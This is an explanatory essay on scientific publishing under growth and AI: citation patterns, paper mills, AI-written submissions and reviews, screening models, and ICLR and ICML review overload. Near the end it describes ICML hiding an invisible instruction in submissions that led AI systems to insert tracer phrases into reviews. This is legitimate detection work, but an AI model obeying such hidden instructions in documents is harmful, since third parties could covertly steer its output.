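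The pattern fits this explanation, but fields also get older as they grow, and an older field might settle on its classics whatever its size. Chu and Evans find an effect of size after allowing for time, but accept that they can't rule out other causes. I would also be careful about equating citations with attention for the most cited papers.

 Many of the most famous papers describe a standard method, and researchers cite them out of habit.

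Checking a given number of the most cited papers covers more of a field's citations when citations are more concentrated, but in this field concentration didn't keep pace with growth. The top 0.1% of a field with 100,000 papers a year contains about as many papers as the top 1% of a field a tenth the size. Checking that many papers would cover 8.6% of citations in the smaller field and 5.7% in the larger one. Tenfold growth therefore reduces the share of citations covered by about a third, much less than the nine-tenths drop in the share of papers covered.

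### How quickly attention fades

Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, tracked citations to papers in medicine, biology, chemistry and physics up to 2010, mainly the most-cited tenth. Citations to a paper usually peaked two to seven years after publication, then fell roughly exponentially. The decline became steeper over the decades, but its rate hardly changed when they measured time by the number of papers published instead of in years. Papers seem to lose attention after a certain number of newer papers have come out, which now happens sooner.

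Other studies appear to find the opposite. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) found that the cited half-life of journals, the median age of their cited articles, averaged 6.5 years and was growing by 0.13 years annually. Both findings can be true, because one tracks citations to a given paper over time, while the other measures the age of the papers being cited. *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum* (Singh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2015) found both patterns in the same computer-science data. Old papers as a group received a growing share of citations, but the share going to papers from 1971–1980 fell from 70.5% in that decade to 29.2%, 6.4% and 2.8% in the next three.

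Singh and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of old papers available to cite. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a literature that grows at a steady rate, the number of old papers grows no faster than the number of new ones. Their data also start in 1960, so the earliest years had almost no old papers to count. Better search engines may account for some of the rest.

The fate of an individual paper matters more for catching errors. If the pattern that Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found continued and annual output tripled, attention to a paper would fade in about a third of the time. This is a long extrapolation from decades in which output grew by a few percent a year. But publishers already take years to act on concerns, so a retraction can easily come after a paper has received most of its citations.

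### Public criticism and retraction

Some readers report the problems they find. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, compared the growth of this criticism with the growth of suspected paper-mill articles. Paper mills sell mass-produced, often fabricated papers to people who need publications. The table gives the doubling times of four yearly counts and the growth rates they imply.

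| Articles counted | Where the count comes from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | OpenAlex, an open index of journal and conference papers | 15 years | 5% |
| Articles with comments on PubPeer | Comments by people up to early 2024 | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted articles | Retraction Watch's database | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected paper-mill articles | Lists compiled by experts | 1.5 years | 59% |

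The same article can appear in all of the last three rows. Retractions include honest mistakes as well as fraud. Most PubPeer comments report a problem, but an article counts if it has even one comment, however minor the complaint. Experts have singled out the nearly 33,000 suspected articles, typically because they share content or have unexpected similarities with other articles.

Retractions and public comments have grown much faster than the literature. At these rates, the share of articles with a PubPeer comment doubles about every five years. But commenting started from almost nothing, and by early 2024 people had commented on about 105,000 articles in total, less than 2% of the number published in 2020 alone.

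The number of suspected paper-mill articles has grown faster still, and its ratio to the number of retractions doubles in less than three years. Publishers had retracted 28.7% of the suspected articles that Richardson and colleagues could find in OpenAlex. The researchers estimate that only about 25% will ever be retracted. This is lower than the current share because they assume that suspected articles will keep growing faster than retractions. The final share could be higher if publishers retract articles faster. In 2023 most retractions came in batches of more than ten, which is presumably quicker than handling each article separately.

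The 1.5-year doubling time is the least certain number in the table. It is based on the number of suspect articles experts have found, which depends on how many the mills produce and how hard the experts look. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection could produce a false trend, and that large-scale fraud may have existed all along. The experts they cite believe that most paper-mill articles remain undetected, so the true number is probably much higher than 33,000. Its growth, however, could be slower than 59% a year.

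Some evidence suggests that the differences between fields are real. In six related areas of RNA biology, journals published corrections for a similar share of papers, between 1.5% and 2.5%. But retractions ranged from about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for those on microRNAs and cancer. If readers recheck papers about equally often in each area, paper mills must favour some areas over others. However, authors often report their own small mistakes, so similar correction rates don't prove that critics searched equally hard. The comparison also doesn't measure growth over time.

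### Whether unread papers do harm

Perhaps most of these papers don't matter. If nobody reads a fabricated paper, nobody relies on it, and critics can spend their time on the papers people use. Citation counts partly support this. *Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (2022) found that fewer than half of the papers in the American Physical Society's journals had been cited more than once in the previous ten years.

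The argument works for papers that go unused. Richardson and colleagues found that a journal about HIV care, one of those in which a broker guaranteed publication, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts. The article is unlikely to have misled any doctors. Such a paper may still have helped its author win a job over an honest candidate, and it took up reviewers' time if it was peer reviewed, but its claims did no damage.

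A paper without citations may still have readers, though. Doctors and engineers who use papers but don't write any leave no citations. Even an unread paper cites other papers. Paper mills can sell those citations, which raise the counts that many readers use to decide what to trust.

The argument fails more seriously when reviewers combine many papers into one result. Systematic reviewers try to find every study on a question, including obscure ones, and usually weight each by its precision, which depends largely on its size, regardless of how well known it is. Suppose ten honest trials of 100 patients each find, on average, that a drug has no effect. A paper mill then publishes three trials of 200 patients each, all reporting an improvement of half a standard deviation. Weighted by size, the thirteen trials together show an improvement of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval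 of roughly 0.09 to 0.29, so the drug appears to work. A method that allows for real differences between trials would give a wider interval, and careful reviewers might spot the fabricated trials and exclude them. If they don't, doctors who read only the review will be relying on three fabricated papers they have never heard of.

AI systems can do something similar with less human reading. Richardson and colleagues warn that language models can't yet tell sound papers from poor or fraudulent ones, and that this gets harder as fraudulent papers multiply. They didn't test the claim, and newer models may do better. But a system that searches for papers on a topic can return one that no person has read, because the paper only has to match the question. Ranking the results by citations would make this less likely, but it would also send readers back to the same famous papers.

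A false paper that nobody reads does no harm, but it also goes uncorrected. If a review or an AI system uses it ten years later, there will probably be no PubPeer comment or retraction notice to warn anyone.

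## Organization Science after ChatGPT: what cheaper manuscripts do to screening

*Organization Science*, a leading management journal, has published unusually detailed figures on which manuscripts its editors reject before review. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews that the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026. All four are editors there, so they could include rejected manuscripts, which studies of published papers leave out.

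### How the editors measured AI writing

The editors ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0% (fully human) to 100% (fully AI-generated), and sorted the submissions into four groups with cut-offs at 15%, 30% and 70%. Abstracts from the 23 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 served as a test for false alarms, and nearly all of them scored as human, whether or not their authors worked in an English-speaking country. An independent evaluation that the editors cite found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human texts and missed 0.5% to 4% of AI-written ones.

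An abstract is a small part of a paper, so the team also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. Papers with heavily AI-written abstracts were usually heavily AI-written overall, but the match was loose enough that abstract scores are better for comparing groups of manuscripts than for judging a single one.

Pangram also detects AI use only in the writing. A paper gets a low score if an AI system ran the whole analysis but the researcher wrote up the results by hand. It also gets a low score if the researcher drafted it with AI and revised it thoroughly, as Gartenberg and colleagues did with their own article, which scored 8.8%. A high score therefore identifies authors who used AI and left most of its prose unchanged.

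### More submissions and harder prose

The study's headline figure is a 42% rise in submissions since ChatGPT's release. It compares January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025, so the "before" period includes ChatGPT's whole first year. According to the study's other counts, the journal received about 97 submissions a month in the 23 months before the release and 121 a month in the 39 months after it, a rise of 24%. Most of the growth seems to have come after the first year. Even the 24% rise is large by the journal's standards, since submissions rose about 20% during the pandemic.

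Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth to AI, because the number of submissions scoring under 15% fell while the other three groups grew. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if an author who would have submitted anyway now drafts with AI, the submission can move from one group to another without adding to the total.

Their comparison of business schools is more persuasive. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing more in those journals. The team matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar records before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, each of the more responsive schools sent the journal about 0.1 more submissions a month than its match, or roughly five a month in total. Hardly any of the difference came from human-written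 papers, so AI probably did produce some extra manuscripts at schools where careers depend on publication counts.

But more than half of those extra manuscripts scored between 15% and 30%, and papers in that range did as well with editors as human-written ones. When the team left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the effect shrank by a third, and the increase in the most AI-heavy papers was no longer statistically significant. So the incentive to publish seems to have brought in many ordinary papers along with the bad ones.

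The editors also report that writing quality has fallen. Their main measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. The average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. That figure compares single months at either end of a long decline, and the average across all submissions since ChatGPT's release is only about 0.25 standard deviations below the mean. AI-heavy abstracts had more jargon and more abstract nouns, but also less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. The prose has become harder to read, but whether it has become worse in other ways depends on which measures one trusts.

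### What happened to the AI-heavy manuscripts

The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. The last column counts only manuscripts that editors had either rejected or invited the authors to revise after review.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, of those decided after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 23% |
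| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

The last column matters because AI-heavy manuscripts are more recent. Almost a third of those that went to reviewers had neither outcome yet, compared with 6% in the lowest group, so the 3.2% will probably rise a little.

Editors desk-rejected 62% of submissions with AI scores above 30% and 43% of the rest. (The article describes the gap as nearly 30 percentage points, which fits only the most AI-heavy group.) The editors probably did not recognise the prose as AI-generated. This evidence suggests that editors still caught many manuscripts reviewers would have disliked, even with a quick look.

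They were probably recognising the author's general standard of work. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the ones with more AI writing did no worse. The comparison covers only authors who submitted more than once, and they may differ from the newcomers who use AI most. But it suggests that heavy AI writing is more common among authors whose papers tend to fail anyway, and that banning AI prose would do little to improve those papers.

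Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had the most to gain from AI, but their desk-rejection rate was 32 percentage points higher than that of other teams with similar AI scores. Using AI did not narrow that gap.

To keep up the screening, the journal went from six to eleven deputy editors, who make the first decision, and from about 30 to 60 active senior editors. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. With these additions, the load on each reviewer has stayed about level.

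The team found 1.9% of the most AI-heavy rejected manuscripts in other journals (about eight papers), against 0.8% of those with AI scores under 15% (about 33 papers). Both percentages are implausibly low for a journal whose rejects include five-year-old manuscripts, so the search must have missed many.

### What happened to the reviews

More than 30% of the journal's reviews now contain some AI writing. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, and may review different papers, so the team compared reviews of the same manuscript and accounted for each reviewer's habits. AI-written reviews were about as long as human ones but much harder to read. They used a quarter of a standard deviation more words about theory and correspondingly fewer about data.

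Word counts are a crude measure of what a reviewer examined. Still, the shift is unfortunate, because a review that discusses the theory at length but takes the dataset on trust may not be a check at all.

The team found no sign that AI-written reviews changed editors' decisions, perhaps because editors ignored them and relied on the human reviewers. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15-point rise in rejections for a manuscript whose reviews were entirely AI-written.

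### What one journal cannot show

A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from those of other changes after 2022. For example, the journal may have gained prestige or drawn authors away from journals they trusted less. The school comparison addresses part of this problem, but it relies on a measure of incentives that the editors call noisy.

Management research also relies heavily on written argument, so AI prose may matter more there than in a field where reviewers begin with a proof or measurements. The study judges papers by whether the journal's editors and reviewers liked them. Nobody replicated or reanalysed the findings, so we can't tell from the figures whether more false results got through.

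### Output per author, and polish as a screening signal

Following the same authors over time gives a better idea of whether people write more once they have AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its wording with the originals, and used the differences to identify later abstracts written with AI help. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract.

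After adopting language models, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, an archive for biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The gains ranged from 24%, for authors with European names at institutions in English-speaking countries posting on arXiv, to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posting on bioRxiv. This pattern makes sense if the models mostly reduce the work of writing in a second language.

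These percentages may be too high. The method can only record someone as an adopter when they post a paper, and each additional paper is another chance to be flagged. A busy year could therefore look like an effect of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to show causation. On the other hand, their data end in June 2024, and the models have become far more capable since.

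They also found that preprints written without AI were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted preprints were less likely to appear in one if their prose was more complex. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

Complex prose here means prose with a low Flesch score, which Gartenberg and colleagues call bad writing. At *Organization Science*, manuscripts with easier-to-read abstracts did slightly better with editors, but a difference of one standard deviation in readability changed the chance of desk rejection by less than three percentage points. The editors were therefore judging manuscripts mostly on something other than readability.

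An editor who knew which manuscripts had AI help could still use dense, polished prose as a signal, treating it as a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. But editors usually don't know, and when the groups are mixed, the two relationships partly cancel out, leaving polish a poor guide to quality.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the author's name and institution. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what would follow. Readers in the model can ignore a paper, check it or trust it, and they know only the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the paper is right. Suppose that using a correct result gains a reader 1, using a wrong one loses 2, and checking subtracts 0.2. Readers then ignore authors with reputations below 0.2, check those up to 0.9 and trust the rest. As papers multiply, readers' time becomes scarcer, which raises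 the effective deduction for checking. When it reaches 0.5, readers check only authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75, and at two-thirds they check nobody.

So readers skip papers by unknown authors and stop criticizing papers by famous ones. An experiment that Kuhle cites suggests that reviewers already favor well-known authors. When a paper carried only the name of its Nobel laureate coauthor, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it carried only the name of a junior coauthor.

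### Achim's model: cheaper papers and easier imitation

Achim's model adds another signal to prose and reputation, a paper's scope, or how much it attempts. Weak researchers used to find it hard to produce an ambitious paper with several experiments, so scope helped editors decide which papers deserved a close look.

Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor does not. Each researcher chooses a scope, which the editor can see, and the editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want deep reviews, because a review that confirms a claim turns it into established knowledge. Reviewers volunteer their time according to how much knowledge they expect each hour of reviewing to establish.

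Write $v$ for the value a researcher gets from review and $c$ for the cost of producing the paper. The editor can keep weak and strong researchers apart only if

$$v(\text{ambitious}) - v(\text{modest}) \le c(\text{ambitious}) - c(\text{modest})$$

for the weak researcher. The left side is the gain from passing off weak work as strong and receiving the deeper review. The right side is what the disguise costs. AI lowers the right side.

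### An illustration with two types of researcher

The following numbers are invented. A journal receives 50 papers from strong researchers and 50 from weak ones, and reviewers have 300 hours. A confirmed claim is worth 10 points if the paper is strong and 3 if it is weak. The chance of confirming a claim is 30% after one hour of review, 60% after three and 80% after five, rising evenly between those points. Reviewing for more than five hours adds little.

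An editor who could tell strong papers from weak ones would give the strong ones five hours of review each and the weak ones one hour, which establishes 445 points of knowledge. A weak researcher whose paper gets one hour of review expects 0.9 points. Writing an ambitious paper and getting five hours would raise that to 2.4, a gain of 1.5. If the ambitious paper takes extra effort worth 4 points, no weak researcher will write one, and the editor can sort papers by their ambition.

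If AI reduces the extra cost, nothing changes until it falls below 1.5. Once it reaches 1, the editor has to shrink the reward for imitation to match, by moving review time from ambitious papers to modest ones. When the extra cost is zero, any difference in review time would encourage imitation, so every paper gets three hours.

| Extra cost of an ambitious paper | Hours per strong paper | Hours per weak paper | Points from 300 hours | Hours reviewers then offer | Points established |
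|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 445 | 300 | 445 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 427 | 291 | 420 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 390 | 270 | 361 |

The fourth column isolates the effect of misdirected scrutiny. Reviewers work as long and as carefully as before but spend more of their time on papers with little to establish, so the total falls by 12%. The last two columns add the reviewers' response, assuming they offer hours in proportion to the points they expect per hour. They withdraw a tenth of their time, and the loss grows to 19%.

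The illustration leaves out the editor's option to demand more from an ambitious paper, say six experiments instead of three. This restores some of the difficulty of imitating one, but reviewers then have six experiments to examine. Achim proves that preserving any fixed difference in reward this way eventually takes more reviewing time than any finite pool of reviewers can supply.

### When the bottleneck appears

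The general result is that past some level of technology, making papers easier to produce can no longer increase the knowledge that peer review establishes or the time reviewers offer, and may reduce both. The editor in the model always chooses the best available policy, so running the journal better can't avoid the problem. In some versions of the model, the decline stops when the editor gives up on sorting and treats everyone alike. Making papers even easier to produce then has no effect, as in the last row of the table.

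Any loss gets bigger when reviewers withdraw. With the simplest cost function, their withdrawal multiplies the loss by 2/(2 − *e*), where *e* is the percentage by which established knowledge rises when reviewing time rises by 1%. If *e* is 0.5, the loss grows by a third.

All of this depends on the editor being unable to see quality. If the editor can see it, making papers easier to produce doesn't reduce reviewing time or established knowledge, and in the illustration the editor would get 445 points in every row. Even a loss of established knowledge doesn't have to leave society worse off, because researchers also save the labour of writing.

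*Organization Science* seems to fall between the two cases. Its editors rejected 70% of the most AI-heavy manuscripts before review, so most of the would-be imitators never reached reviewers. But Pangram detects careless users. An author who used AI to imitate strong work and then revised the prose would be in the groups with low AI scores, and the study can't measure how many authors did this.

The model also assumes that authors want scrutiny and that reviewers leave when papers get weaker, and both assumptions are open to doubt. Many authors would prefer a light review and a quick acceptance to a deep review, and if so, imitators are attracted by some reward other than scrutiny. Achim cites a survey in which a paper's likely contribution was among reviewers' main reasons for accepting an invitation, but in Silverchair's survey the most common reason was knowing the editor. Reviewers who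 accept as a favour to an editor won't necessarily leave because the papers have become weaker. The fall in accepted invitations also began long before ChatGPT, so it can't confirm the model.

### The feedback between submissions and accuracy

Bergstrom and Gross reach a similar worry by a different argument. In their model, an elite journal has a fixed number of places, and authors know roughly how good their papers are. Authors submit if the chance of acceptance justifies the effort of submitting. If publication is worth five times that effort, they need a 20% chance, and if it is worth ten times that effort, they need a 10% chance.

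Authors therefore do much of the screening themselves, by not submitting papers they expect to fail. This works only while reviews are accurate. If reviewers make more mistakes, they accept more mediocre papers and reject more good ones, so more authors submit mediocre work. The journal then has to ask more of its best reviewers or use less suitable ones, which makes reviews even less accurate and increases submissions again. The process eventually stabilizes, but with more submissions and worse reviews than the original disturbance alone would have caused.

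Having several elite journals adds to the load, because authors can take a rejected paper to the next one. In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit indefinitely. Only the best papers are then worth submitting, and all of them eventually get published. Reviewers contribute only by making the process unpleasant enough to deter everyone else from submitting.

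In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the harm comes from the number of submissions, and an hour of reviewing yields a less accurate judgment. In Achim's, the number of researchers is fixed and an hour of reviewing is as accurate as before, but the editor spends it on the wrong papers. Both effects could easily occur at once. AI fits more naturally into Achim's model, because Bergstrom and Gross take the papers as given and count the delay before publication, which AI does not shorten, among the drawbacks of submitting.

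The evidence from *Organization Science* is mixed for both. Reviews have shifted away from data, which could make them less accurate. But the journal recruited enough editors to keep the load per reviewer steady, and that load drives the feedback. Thousands of journals probably couldn't all double their senior editors at once, since they would be recruiting from much the same pool of people.

### Better screening, better tools and fees

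In Achim's model, editors can relieve the bottleneck with better information before review or with tools that make each check quicker, and reviewers respond by offering at least as much time as before. Kuhle's result also reverses if AI reduces the time needed to check a paper by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write one. Readers then check a wider range of authors.

Early screening doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In the conference simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, even when each ranking of the short summaries is three times as noisy as a full review, the conference accepts 86% of the papers in the top 3–10%, still more than under the current process. Most of this accuracy comes from averaging over many readers, which fails if they all make the same mistake. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes giving the first reading to a trained language model instead, which would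 make shared mistakes more of a danger.

Bergstrom and Gross find that desk rejection by a reasonably well-informed editor benefits authors, readers and reviewers when there is only one elite journal. When several elite journals share reviewers, each will probably reject too few papers at the desk, because it gets the full benefit of an extra review while the resulting reviewer fatigue harms all of them.

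Submission fees could deter weak researchers from imitating strong ones, as the effort of writing did before AI removed it. In the illustration, suppose writing takes no effort and the journal charges extra for ambitious papers. A weak researcher gains 1.5 points from imitation and a strong one gains 5 from the deeper review, so any charge between those amounts deters only the weak one and restores the full 445. The charge has to rise with the paper's scope, because a flat fee discourages some people from submitting but doesn't stop a weak researcher who does submit from imitating a strong one.

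Most existing fees are flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a fee, with a median of $143. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once, though they worry about penalising people who produce a lot of good work. Such a fee would target volume and leave most authors unaffected. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2025) explores an alternative in which authors can challenge a first rejection at a cost to themselves. Authors who know their paper is good have more reason to challenge, so the journal learns something about the paper from their decision.

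Any charge also favours people with money, and strong researchers at poor universities may be the first to drop out. Bergstrom and Gross add that a journal that raises its submission costs when its rivals don't could attract weaker authors. The strongest authors would be accepted at a rival anyway and have no reason to pay more, while weaker ones might gladly pay to face less competition. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why journals try to keep the cost of submitting low even when they have too many submissions.

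## ICLR 2026: a conference with 19,490 papers to review

Instead of charging a submission fee, machine-learning conferences usually require authors who submit a paper to review several others. The main conferences in this field do what journals do in other fields, so acceptance at one counts as publication when researchers apply for jobs and grants.

A journal editor can keep a manuscript waiting while looking for reviewers, but a conference has a fixed date, so thousands of papers go through review in the same few weeks. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, took papers for its 2027 meeting until 25 September 2026 and scheduled the release of reviews for 5 November. Software helps match each paper with about four reviewers, who don't see the authors' names. The authors then reply, the reviewers can change their scores, and an area chair, who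 oversees about a dozen papers, recommends a decision. Authors should hear the result on 16 December, less than twelve weeks after the submission deadline, according to a Chinese account of the first round of reviews, 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026).

### Submissions and drafted reviewers

According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. That is growth of about 18% a year. ICLR has grown faster, from 11,603 submissions for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026, a rise of 68% in one year.

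ICLR 2027 reportedly received 60,000 submissions. This unofficial figure comes from a social-media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026), who was passing on another researcher's claim that ICLR had received more submissions than in all its previous years combined. It may include papers that the organisers later threw out for breaking a quota. (The table in the post lists 55,972 for 2026, which must be the running total since 2013.) Even if the true number is a third lower, submissions doubled in a year.

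Requiring authors to review ought to solve the journals' problem, because each new paper brings a new reviewer. The 2027 rules, as 机器之心 describes them, require every submission to have at least one qualified author who agrees to review at least three papers. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. Authors who don't do their reviews can have their own papers rejected.

But a paper that gets four reviews and supplies one reviewer, who writes three, leaves the conference one review short, so other people have to do more than the minimum. The rules also exempt papers whose authors all lack the experience to review, and ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewer list. The organisers point out that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified people to read everything.

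The numbers of submissions, reviewers and area chairs in the table come from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026). The last row assumes four reviews per paper in both years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | up 68% |
| Listed reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | up 18% |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | up 99% |
| Reviews needed per listed reviewer | 2.5 | 3.6 | up 42% |

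The number of reviewers grew only about a quarter as fast as the number of papers, so the conference gave each reviewer more to do. In its retrospective on the 2026 process, ICLR counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per active reviewer.

Reviewers' workloads have also grown in software engineering, though more slowly. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* that one conference, ASE, expanded its committee from 148 people to 326 between 2020 and 2025, while submissions rose from 408 to 1,136. With three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 8.3 papers to 10.5. This 26% increase over five years was smaller than ICLR's increase in one year.

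### How much depends on the choice of reviewers

Some people blame this growth for decisions that look random. NeurIPS has twice tested how random its decisions are, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees and comparing the results. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs in 2014, ran the first test, and the 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale.

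| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, the other rejected | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement to expect if committees drew lots | 39% | 35% |

The 23% disagreement rate makes the committees look more consistent than they were at choosing papers to accept, because committees reject most papers and can easily agree to reject a weak one. Counting each committee's list of accepted papers separately, the other committee rejected 51% of those papers in 2021 and 49% in 2014. Rerunning the review with different people would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. In both years, the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from what random selection would produce to perfect agreement.

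These experiments provide no evidence that reviewing became less consistent as the conference grew more than fivefold. Because the 2014 sample is small, a modest change could have gone unnoticed, though a collapse would have been detected. The 95% interval for the change in disagreement runs from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of four.

Consistency is also only part of quality, since two committees can agree on a paper whose main result is wrong. Neither experiment planted errors in the papers, as the *BMJ* trial did, so neither measured how often reviewers catch errors. When Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers years later, they found no relationship between reviewers' scores for the accepted papers and how often those papers were cited.

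The second experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. Since then, NeurIPS submissions have more than doubled, and the conference's chairs believe that growth makes reviewing noisier. In 2025 they had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and they relied less on letting people bid for papers they know about because they worried about reviewers colluding. They also noticed reviewers raising a score just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion. The chairs know the process well, but nobody has measured the effect on decisions.

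A third experiment would be harder to interpret than the first two. If many reviewers on both committees pasted the paper into the same AI model, the committees would probably agree more often, and the process would look more reliable even though reviewers were putting less thought into it.

### The Pangram analysis

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of an ICLR submission, and offered a bounty for an analysis of the whole conference. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone could analyze them. Pangram, the company whose detector the editors of *Organization Science* used, accepted the offer. There were 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to *Nature* figures cited in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

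*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. The papers were less affected, with about 61% mostly human-written and 9% more than half AI text.

A detector of this kind is a classifier, a program that has learned from many examples which patterns are typical of human writing and which are typical of AI writing. For reviews, the company used a newer model that sorts text into five classes, from fully human through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. To estimate false alarms, it ran the model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The model wrongly marked about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and put none in the fully AI-generated class. At 1 in 1,000, 75,800 human reviews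 would produce about 76 false alarms, too few to explain the 15,899 reviews the model flagged.

Pangram sells this detector, and Emi ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, so the company had an interest in a striking result. Its test on old reviews shows how often the model mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. The test leaves out the hardest cases, such as a reviewer who spent three hours on the paper, wrote rough notes and asked a chatbot to turn them into paragraphs, so it doesn't measure how often the model labels such reviews "fully AI-generated". That reviewer may have broken a rule, but still checked the paper. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* tested 18 detectors on a collection of 788,984 AI-written reviews paired with human ones and found it difficult to identify AI text in single reviews.

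Estimating the share of AI text in a whole conference is easier. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated the reviews as a mixture of two sources,

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}},$$

and looked for the share $\alpha$ that best fits the words in the reviews. Suppose that some adjective turns up in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it turns up in 2% of the sentences in this year's reviews, about a tenth of them probably came from AI. With many words instead of one, the estimate becomes fairly precise without accusing anybody in particular. For four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, Liang and colleagues put the share of substantially AI-modified text between 6.5% and 16.9%. That is a share of text and Pangram's 21% is a share of reviews, so the two don't give a growth rate, though AI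 use has very likely increased.

Emi also found that reviews containing more AI-generated text had higher scores. He concludes that reviewers were relying on AI for their judgment as well as their writing, because a reviewer who used AI only to polish the prose would give the same score as before. He may well be right, but it's also possible that lenient or inexperienced reviewers use AI more and would have given high scores anyway. Comparing reviews of the same paper, as the editors of *Organization Science* did, would control for differences between papers but not between reviewers.

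### What organisers did about it

ICLR's 2026 policy let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After the complaints began, ICLR (2025) announced that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs decided whether those reviews were poor. This was a sensible way to use imperfect detectors, but ICLR's retrospective doesn't give the number of marked reviews or the number that were poor.

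The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) produced a more reliable number. It let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding the paper and polishing the review. To detect AI use, it hid an instruction in each submission, invisible to human readers, for any AI system to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. In an earlier test, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

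The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of those reviewers.

The 1% doesn't contradict Pangram's 21%, because it covers only people who had promised to abstain, and the trap catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and copy its answer with little editing. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may have caught only the most careless cases. They also say that they are not judging the quality of the offending reviews.

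Enforcement also used up some of the reviewing capacity it was meant to protect. ICML deleted the offending reviews and all reviews by the 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of theirs. Area chairs may have had to find replacements at short notice. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so that work was wasted.

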